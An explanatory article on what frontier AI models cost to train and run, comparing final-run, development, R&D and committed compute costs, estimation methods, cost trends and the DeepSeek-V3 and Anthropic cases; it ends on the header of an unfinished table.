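# Does frontier AI training keep getting more expensive, and does revenue reduce the need for capital?

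## What counts as the cost of a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when its developer releases it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build such models and spend very large sums on the computers they need. People use "the cost" of a model for amounts that differ by a factor of several thousand. For example, two articles can both be correct when one gives a model's cost as $100 million and the other gives the same company's bill as $900 billion.

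### How developers make and run a model

Most frontier models are large language models, which take in text and produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Such a model is a very long list of numbers, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, which comes first, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts the numbers slightly after each wrong guess. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

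Developers measure this work in compute, meaning computing capacity or the amount of it that a task uses. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Reasoning training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems in steps, has since been growing faster. Epoch AI found its compute growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That pace cannot last long, because reasoning training would soon use as much compute as pretraining. Still, a cost estimate that covers only pretraining, which was reasonable a few years ago, now risks leaving out a real part of the cost.

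After training a model, the developer runs it to answer users' requests, which is called inference. The developer pays for training once per model, however many people use it, but pays for inference with every request. A popular model therefore costs more to run than an unpopular one of the same size.

Both activities need specialized chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel, chiefly Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. An ordinary computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to complete the roughly 10^26 FLOP of a large training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, with demand still exceeding supply.

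### Buying chips, renting them, and spreading the price

Capital expenditure buys things that last, such as chips, buildings and power connections, while operating expenses cover recurring costs such as electricity, rent and salaries. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, at $38 billion in upfront capital expenditure and $0.9 billion a year in operating expenses. Nearly all of the money is therefore needed before the site serves any users.

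That somebody need not be the company that trains the model. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to an equipment company, which uses the money to buy racks of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic could do this without having that money in hand, but lenders had to believe that it would keep up the payments, and for most of the debt the chip company Broadcom also had to promise to cover part of any loss.

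The price of rented compute also depends on the length of the contract. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A multi-year contract is cheaper per hour, but the company generally owes the money even if its customers leave.

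The cost of a training run can depend heavily on how the developer pays for its chips. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips at $40,000 each, paying $40 million upfront, and expects them to last four years. Amortization spreads that price over the four years, at $10 million a year. A training run that uses all the chips for three months then has an amortized cost of $2.5 million, before electricity and staff. A competitor that rents 1,000 identical chips for the same three months at $2 per chip per hour pays about $4.4 million, because the rent also covers the owner's electricity, building, idle months and profit.

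One run on one type of chip can cost $40 million, $4.4 million or $2.5 million, depending on what is counted. The buyer had to raise $40 million in cash before it could start, while an outsider would pay $4.4 million to repeat the run. The amortized cost, $2.5 million, covers only the share of the hardware's life that the run used up. It depends on a guess that the chips will stay useful for four years. If better chips make them worthless after two, it doubles to $5 million.

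### Five amounts with the same name

The narrowest measure of a frontier model's cost is the cost of **the final training run**, the computation that produces the released model. It excludes earlier experiments and abandoned runs. This cost is on the order of a hundred million dollars, based on tens of millions of chip-hours at a few dollars an hour.

The cost of **the whole development of the model** includes all the work outside the final training run, such as small-scale experiments, failed large runs and the use of other models. Epoch AI gives the example of Microsoft's phi-4, for which a stronger model wrote much of the training text. Generating that text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, an unusually high share. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models to imitate a much larger one, Behemoth, so a figure for the smaller models' own runs excludes the cost of training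 Behemoth. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pretraining and post-training but exclude side work such as generating data.

Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's development cost by dividing a company's research spending for a year among the few major models that came out of it. This gives a figure on the order of a billion dollars per model. The division is rough because an experiment that helped one model often helps the next.

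**Yearly R&D compute** avoids that problem because it doesn't assign spending to particular models. It is everything a company spends in a year on compute for developing models, whether or not a product comes of it. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). This implies yearly R&D compute spending of at least about $9 billion, which is on the order of $10 billion.

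The **total yearly compute bill**, which also includes inference, is tens of billions of dollars for a leading developer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

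**The capital committed to future data centers** and the chips inside them is far larger than all of these. A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing capacity in future years. In November 2026 Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Anthropic has not yet spent most of this money, and it is not the price of any one model, because the capacity will train and serve models that nobody has designed yet.

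The five amounts also cover different periods. A final training run lasts weeks or months, a budget covers a year, and Anthropic's commitments run for almost two decades. Comparing the $900.9 billion in commitments with a single quarter's revenue therefore makes the company's finances look worse than they are, while using a hundred-million-dollar training run instead makes them look much better.

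### What revenue has to cover

Arguments about who pays for frontier AI often use two measures of income, run-rate revenue and actual revenue. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that took in $1 million last month has a run rate of $12 million. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) uses this measure to show OpenAI's revenue tripling in a year, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate far exceeds its actual revenue so far. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, a run rate of $68 billion, but its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, based on the quarterly figures Rijo reported.

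Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If the company with $1 million a month in revenue pays $400,000 for the chips and power that answer its users' requests, its gross margin is 60%. Gross margin excludes the cost of training, so a developer can earn a high margin on every request and still lose money overall. Anthropic did roughly that in the first half of 2026. Its customers paid it $16.3 billion, and serving them took less than a third of its compute bill, or under $3 billion. Research and other expenses exceeded the remaining revenue, leaving an operating loss of $693 million.

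A company can need capital even if its model makes a profit, because capital need is the money it must find before the resulting revenue arrives. The invented company needed its $40 million on the first day, however well its model sold a year later. It could use past profits or outside capital, which is money from investors or lenders rather than customers.

### The two questions and the positions on them

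People who disagree about whether frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, or whether a developer needs less capital once customers pay for its models, are often talking about different costs. The cost of the final training run could stay flat for years while R&D compute multiplied. Revenue could cover all of this year's compute bill and still fall far short of the cost of the chips on order for next year.

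A common view is that costs rise with each generation because developers get better models largely by using more compute. Epoch AI holds that keeping up the recent growth in compute takes exponentially increasing amounts of capital. Anthropic told prospective investors in its share prospectus that its work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Gains in algorithmic efficiency push costs down, since a given capability takes less compute to reach as methods and data improve. Whether total costs rise or fall depends on whether developers keep that saving or spend it on a more capable model.

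Optimists about revenue accept that costs are rising but expect customers to cover them. In their view, better models attract more customers, whose payments fund the compute for still better models, until the developer needs little money from investors. They favor evidence such as the ratio of revenue to compute spending, which Forlini calculated was a little over two to one for Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026.

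Others think that adoption raises the need for capital. New users send more requests, and the developer has to secure the chips to answer them before the subscription revenue comes in. Cheaper computing may not reduce this need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes compute costs as falling sharply while usage grows even faster, so total spending keeps rising. It calls this a Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

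A last group doubts that money decides the race at all. They think the scarce resources are talented researchers, access to chips and power, and the ability to turn these into a product people want. Even a well-funded company cannot buy chips that a supplier has promised to someone else. Anthropic is the usual example. Epoch AI judges that it was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025", yet its run-rate revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion that year. OpenAI, by contrast, has presented its larger supply of compute to investors as a reason to back it, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

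## How to estimate the cost of a single training run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a final training run, but outsiders can estimate it from a few public numbers. They work out how much compute the run used, convert that into hours of chip time, and multiply by a price per hour. The inputs are uncertain enough that two careful estimates can differ by a factor of three or four.

### Estimating the compute

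In pretraining, a model uses about six operations per parameter for every token it trains on:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To predict a token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

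Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, only the parameters used per token count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high.

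Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Generating the model's attempts takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training on those attempts takes about six more, though the developer may discard some instead. Developers almost never publish how many tokens their models generated during reinforcement learning, so outsiders have to guess its share of the total. If reinforcement learning used half as much compute as pretraining, an estimate based only on pretraining leaves out a third of the total.

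An estimator who knows the hardware can skip the model's size entirely:

compute in FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second that a chip can perform, according to its maker. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that BLOOM, an open model from 2022, reached 48% on Nvidia's A100 chips. When both kinds of information are public, the two estimates can be checked against each other.

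### From compute to dollars

A run of 10^26 FLOP might use chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so the run needs 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 32,000 chips would take about 90 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

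Utilization greatly affects the cost. The same run costs $185 million at 30% utilization and $111 million at 50%. Outsiders usually have to assume a value, and they can easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

The number format also affects the cost. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic for V3 in an 8-bit format. The cost doesn't necessarily halve, because the connections between chips don't get any faster, so the chips may spend more time waiting for data. If utilization falls from 40% to 30%, the example run costs $93 million instead of $69 million. Estimators also need to check which peak speed they are using, because chipmakers often advertise one that is twice as high and applies only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros, which is rarely true in training.

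Newer chips cost more per hour but usually less per operation. The A100, from 2020, has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the example run would take about 223 million chip-hours on A100s. A100s would have to rent for as little as 62 cents an hour to match an H100 at $2. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in the same format, so it is cheaper for this job if its rent is less than about 2.3 times the H100's.

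### Which hourly price to use

The assumption of $2 an hour was low for most of 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of compute every month, reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Meanwhile, AI companies were charging their own customers less per token, as Phillips (2026) described in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*.

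H100 rentals have no single market price at any given moment. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, lists a much wider range, from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. The example run costs $103 million at the lowest price and $485 million at the highest.

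Prices for the B200 are even harder to determine. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives $3.68 an hour for April 2026, when an H100 cost about $2.80 on the same firm's index. At those prices the B200 was clearly the better deal. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 by November 28, which would make the older H100 cheaper to train on. But the two B200 prices come from different measures, which probably explains some of the jump. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market brief, notes that one index had the B200 rising from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months while SemiAnalysis recorded only a mild increase.

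| Assumptions for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilization, $2.00 an hour | 69 million | $139 million |
| Same, at 30% utilization | 93 million | $185 million |
| Same, at 50% utilization | 56 million | $111 million |
| H100, 8-bit, 40% utilization, $2.00 | 35 million | $69 million |
| H100, 8-bit, 30% utilization, $2.00 | 46 million | $93 million |
| H100, 16-bit, 40%, $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 69 million | $190 million |
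| H100, 16-bit, 40%, $3.53 (advertised price, October 2026) | 69 million | $245 million |
| B200, 16-bit, 40%, $3.68 (April 2026) | 31 million | $114 million |
| B200, 16-bit, 40%, $9.52 (November 2026) | 31 million | $294 million |

It is also unclear where prices were heading at the end of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of chips, while CFi.CN reported on December 4 that spot prices were stable apart from a small, one-time dip in the on-demand market.

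Frontier developers mostly don't pay any of these prices. SemiAnalysis explains that most rentals are privately negotiated contracts, and that AI labs dominate the market for deals of four to five years. A company that signed such a contract in 2024 still pays the 2024 rate. The best price to use in an estimate is therefore a long-term contract rate from around the time the developer obtained the chips. Today's advertised price is easier to find but can be far from what the developer pays.

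### Three ways to price the same run

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University compared three methods of turning chip-hours into a cost. They started with a database of 796 notable AI models and narrowed it to 276 that came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had compute estimates. They then kept the 41 that were among the ten most compute-intensive models at release. Because this defines the frontier by compute, it would exclude a very capable model with a small training run.

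**Amortized hardware plus energy** is the method they prefer. It charges the run for the value that the hardware lost while the run was using it. They begin with the price of a chip, multiply by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, and multiply by another 1.23 for the network that connects the servers. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips do more per dollar. The cost of the hardware is then:

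amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start of the run × chip-years × 0.32

The 0.32 is the same depreciation rate in continuous form. Electricity comes on top.

Suppose the H100s in the example cost $30,000 each when new. Servers and networking bring that to about $60,000 per chip, and after three years the hardware is worth about $23,000 per chip. The run takes 69 million chip-hours, or about 7,900 chip-years, so the hardware loses about $59 million in value during the run. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $6 million. The total is $65 million, less than half the $139 million rental bill. With new chips, though, the same method gives about $160 million, which is more than the rental bill.

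The depreciation rate looks too steep for 2026. SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, which would not happen if the chips had lost more than half of their value. But this has a limited effect on the cost estimate, because slower depreciation makes the chips worth more when the run begins and also means the run uses up a smaller fraction of that value. When Cottier and colleagues tried higher and lower depreciation rates, their cost estimates changed by only 10 to 15% on average.

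On average, 44% of the cost under this method went to AI chips, 29% to the rest of the server, 17% to networking and 9% to energy. An estimate based only on chip prices would leave out more than half of the cost.

**Cloud rental** multiplies chip-hours by a historical rental price. Cottier and colleagues used the price for a three-year commitment where they could, because cloud companies had quoted them rates well below the public ones. This method still gave costs about twice as high on average as the amortized method. An owner doesn't pay the cloud company's profit, and large developers that do rent often have private deals. The gap can be very wide in a shortage. CFi.CN estimates that at late-2026 rents a cloud company recovers the cost of a B200 in about nine months, so an owner who uses the chip for four years pays much less per hour.

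The amortized method can also give too low an estimate, because it leaves out the data center building, maintenance and site staff. Cottier and colleagues could compare their estimates with real costs for only two models. Meta's training log for OPT-175B, an open model from 2022, implies a cost of $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million, and the amortized method, which they prefer, gave $700,000. For BLOOM, the likely cost of $1.2 million fell between the two estimates. They put the uncertainty of an amortized estimate at a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs and about five for those trained on Google's TPUs, which had no sale price at the time.

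This uncertainty affects cost estimates for single models much more than comparisons over time. Both methods produced nearly the same growth rate, about 2.4 to 2.5 times a year.

**Full development cost** adds the cost of staff and of compute for experiments. Cottier and colleagues applied this method to only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They counted the contributors each developer listed (25 for GPT-3, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra) and estimated how much of their time went into the model. They estimated median pay at $330,000 a year, including taxes and company shares.

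Staff made up 29 to 49% of the full cost, hardware 47 to 64% and energy only 2 to 6%. Without company shares, the staff portion falls to 19 to 33%. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues think it is unusually high, partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply and partly because the model's contributor list is so long. The staff estimates are the weakest part of the study, because contributor lists give little indication of how many months each person worked. Still, an estimate that covers only computers probably misses a quarter or more of the cost of developing these models.

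### The cluster costs far more than the run

Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortized cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. The hardware cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times as much. Across the models they studied, the purchase price was usually 10 to 100 times the amortized cost.

The same is true of the example run. At $30,000 per chip, buying its 32,000 chips with servers and networking would cost about $1.9 billion, although the run uses up only $65 million of that value if the chips are three years old. The smaller figure is useful for judging whether the model was worth training, and the larger one for judging who could afford to train it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) warned in their summary of the study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, that developers will struggle to raise the money for hardware unless investors believe that AI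 will earn it back.

Renting lowers this barrier but does not remove it. SemiAnalysis's published contract prices assume the customer pays 25% in advance. For the example run at $2 an hour, that is about $35 million before training starts, and more if the developer must sign for longer than the run needs.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of these methods because DeepSeek published its chip-hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.576 million.

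The chip-hours are plausible. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the pretraining chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip. That is about a third of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and a sixth with 8-bit numbers, and neither would be extraordinary. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to predict a similar total, about 2.5 million chip-hours. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's design still follows the usual relationship between a model's size and its compute.

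The price was also reasonable for the time. According to SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 contracts cost between $1.90 and $2.10 an hour in the last quarter of 2024. At the firm's broader index price for that quarter, $3.91 an hour, the same run would have cost $10.9 million.

DeepSeek states in its technical report that the $5.576 million cost of V3 covers only the official training, not earlier research or test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute is typically 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, which would bring DeepSeek's compute cost to between $7 million and $22 million. The reported figure also excludes salaries and the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, one of which was used to improve V3's reasoning during post-training.

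The total also excludes the purchase of the cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at the $30,000 per chip assumed above, or $124 million with servers and networking. A competitor with $5.6 million could have rented the chip-hours for the final run, but only if it already knew exactly which model to train and made no mistakes.

Many people nevertheless treated $5.6 million as the price of a frontier model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with estimates of $50 to $100 million for GPT-4 and describes V3 as much more cost-efficient. Both figures are for training, so the comparison is fairer than one with a company's whole budget. But GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than two years before V3 came out, and developers' chips and methods improved in between.

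*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges that some critics doubted DeepSeek's numbers, but it still credits the company's methods with a real improvement. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train, about 11 times as many as V3. Josephson attributes the difference to better algorithms, including V3's mixture-of-experts design and shorter number formats.

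The mixture-of-experts design can explain nearly all of that gap in chip-hours. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. DeepSeek's achievement was to get comparable or better performance with so much less computation per token. This makes its low cost believable, but it also means a competitor could use the same design to train a much larger model for what Llama cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects companies to do this. In a passage Josephson quotes, he writes that gains in efficiency "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by the company's finances.

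## How to tell whether training runs are getting more expensive

Researchers look for a trend in training costs by plotting the estimated costs of many models against their release dates and fitting a line. They use the logarithm of the cost, because anything that grows by the same factor every year then forms a straight line:

log10(cost) ≈ a + b × year

With a slope of b, costs multiply by 10^b each year. A slope of 0.38 means that costs multiply by about 2.4 every year and double roughly every nine months.

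If every cost estimate is three times too low, the estimated growth rate stays the same. A poor choice of which models to include is a bigger problem because it can change that rate.

### Which models count

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates that the cost of the final training run grew roughly threefold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. For the 25 systems since late 2015 that used unusually large amounts of compute, the cost grew only about 1.6-fold a year.

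The largest runs grew more slowly than ordinary ones, mainly because two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute for their time that later large runs were modest by comparison. Epoch AI pointed out that this difference in growth rates could not last, since ordinary systems would soon have overtaken the largest ones.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training models in the top ten by compute has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which is between those two rates.

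| Models in the sample | Years | Growth in run cost per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 systems of all sizes | 2009–2022 | 3.1× | 2.3–3.6× |
| 25 unusually large systems | 2015–2022 | 1.6× | 1.3–2.5× |
| 41 top-ten models, amortized cost | 2015–2023 | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× |
| 22 top-ten models, leaving out those trained on TPUs | 2015–2023 | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× |
| 36 top-ten models, cloud rental price | 2015–2023 | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× |

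Leaving out Google's TPUs raises the rate from 2.4 to 3.0. Cottier and colleagues had to price TPUs at their estimated production cost, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit, so Google's models look cheap by comparison. In Epoch AI's list of training costs, Gemini 1.0 Ultra used more than twice as much compute as GPT-4 but cost $30 million, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. Several of the large recent models in the sample are Google's, which probably lowers the end of the trend line.

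None of these samples selects models by capability, so the fitted line could keep rising even if some of the best models were getting cheaper to train.

### The record and the typical model

A fitted line describes the typical model in the sample, but people usually want to know about the most expensive run so far, and that record rises in jumps. In Epoch AI's list, the record was $4 million in December 2019, for a system that played the video game Dota 2, and still only $5 million in November 2022. GPT-4 raised it to $40 million in March 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B raised it to only $50 million in July 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 raised it to $500 million in July 2025.

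Someone who checked the record training cost in November 2022 or July 2024 could have concluded that costs had nearly stopped rising. Comparing only Llama 3.1 with Grok 4 gives tenfold growth in a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record grew about threefold a year, a little faster than the fitted line's 2.4-fold a year.

A single company's models can also go against the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that each new GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP to keep pace, but it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI still thought OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, including experiments, and predicted that GPT-6 would return to larger runs.

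### Missing models

Both the line and the record depend on what developers disclose. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, noted in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, and that many of those without one are the newest leading models. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic does not appear in Epoch AI's list of training costs.

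Missing data can only make the record too low, because someone may have completed a larger run in secret. It could make the estimate of the typical cost too high or too low. Companies have some reason to publicize a huge cluster and less reason to announce that a model was cheap, so the models with public figures may well be more expensive than the rest.

### Growth in compute, minus cheaper computing

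The cost of a run grows when developers use more compute, and it falls when each operation gets cheaper:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in operations per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Our World in Data gives a slightly lower rate of 4.3-fold a year for all notable models since 2010.

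Cottier and colleagues assume that chip performance per dollar improves about 1.38 times a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.38 gives cost growth of 3.6 times a year, well above the 2.4 they measured. Part of the difference comes from comparing different models and years. The 1.38 figure is also for 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the large one-time savings developers made by switching to shorter number formats.

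Two models from the same list allow a cleaner comparison:

| | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Grok 4 (July 2025) | Change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 24× | 3.9× |
| Amortized cost | $40 million | $500 million | 12.5× | 3.0× |
| Operations per dollar | 5 × 10^17 | 10 × 10^17 | 1.9× | 1.3× |

Cheaper computing therefore offset much less than half of the growth. It may have offset even less in 2026 for companies that rent at current prices, because H100 rental prices rose that year.

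Developers have also increased compute by training for longer. According to Epoch AI, training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomical, and on the current trend, they will reach that length around 2027. Doubling the length of a run doubles its amortized cost but doesn't require more chips. Once runs stop getting longer, the same growth in compute will require a larger cluster, which the developer has to fund before training starts. In Cottier and colleagues' data, the purchase price of the hardware was already growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

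### How the projections turned out

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They multiplied GPT-4's $40 million cost by 2.4 for each of the next 3.8 years, which gives $1.1 billion. Growth rates of 2.0 and 2.9, the ends of their interval, would give $560 million and $2.3 billion.

The highest public compute estimate for any model at the end of 2026 is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At Grok 4's rate of about $1 per 10^18 operations, that comes to about $940 million, close to the projection of about $860 million for that month.

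The 2023 study by Epoch AI had more mixed results. Its trend line for unusually large systems implied a cost of only $80 million at the start of 2030, which Grok 4 far exceeded more than four years earlier. The study counted only the chips, which are a little under half of the full hardware and energy cost, but including the rest would still leave the estimate far too low. Its author's own best guess, adjusted for likely biases in the data, was much closer, at $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025.

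Dario Amodei expected costs to rise faster. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* reports a 2024 interview in which he said the models then on the market cost about $100 million each to train, give or take a factor of two or three. He said models already in training, due later that year or early in 2025, cost closer to $1 billion, and he expected costs to move "more towards $5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026.

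The $100 million figure was about right. GPT-4's amortized cost was $40 million, and estimates based on rental prices are usually about twice as high. The next step, to $1 billion, came somewhat late. Grok 4 would have cost roughly that much at rental prices, but it didn't come out until July 2025. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in mid-2026.

The forecast of $5 to $10 billion looks too high for any model released by the end of 2026. Training GPT-6 Astra on H100s would cost $1.3 billion, by the same method that gives $139 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and at the April 2026 price for one of these, the B200, the run would cost $1.1 billion. At the much higher B200 price of late November, it would cost $2.8 billion, but OpenAI is unlikely to have paid that price for a run it had finished by September.

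OpenAI's statements about its hardware fit the compute estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 million B200-hours, or four months on 100,000 chips, which is a plausible length for a training run. This only weakly confirms the estimate, because Epoch AI may have used the same number of chips to make it.

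Training runs may still reach Amodei's range of $5 to $10 billion, but later than he predicted. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for whatever comes next. Using all of them for four months would cost about $4.3 billion at the April price. Amodei may also have been counting more than the final run, since his range is much closer to what Anthropic spends on R&D compute in a year than to the cost of any run it is likely to have made.

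### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the disclosure, also reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

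Most of the 2026 Claude models cost no more to train than the roughly $100 million that Amodei gave for models of early 2024, assuming the same chip prices as for Astra. The cost of a typical final run at Anthropic therefore seems to have stayed flat or fallen over more than two years, while the record cost of a run rose more than tenfold.

This is strong evidence against the idea that every frontier model must cost more than the last. It comes from Anthropic, which knows the real figures but was also making a point about regulation. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their frontier AI laws, and Anthropic argues that compute has become a poor measure of what a model can do. But since June 2026 it has been asking for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it does not appear to be understating its compute to escape the rules.

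The disclosure does not identify which models exceeded 10^26. "Most" of a year's releases includes small, cheap models, so Anthropic's strongest models could all have exceeded it, as long as at least one model that advanced the frontier did not. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about model sizes on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less.

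Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but reduced that estimate to roughly a quarter as much after the disclosure. The revision shows how uncertain the figures are for models whose developers publish nothing. Nesov's other numbers are also guesses, but they give a sense of what the exceptions might cost.

| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost on H100s at $2.00 | Cost on B200s at $3.68 |
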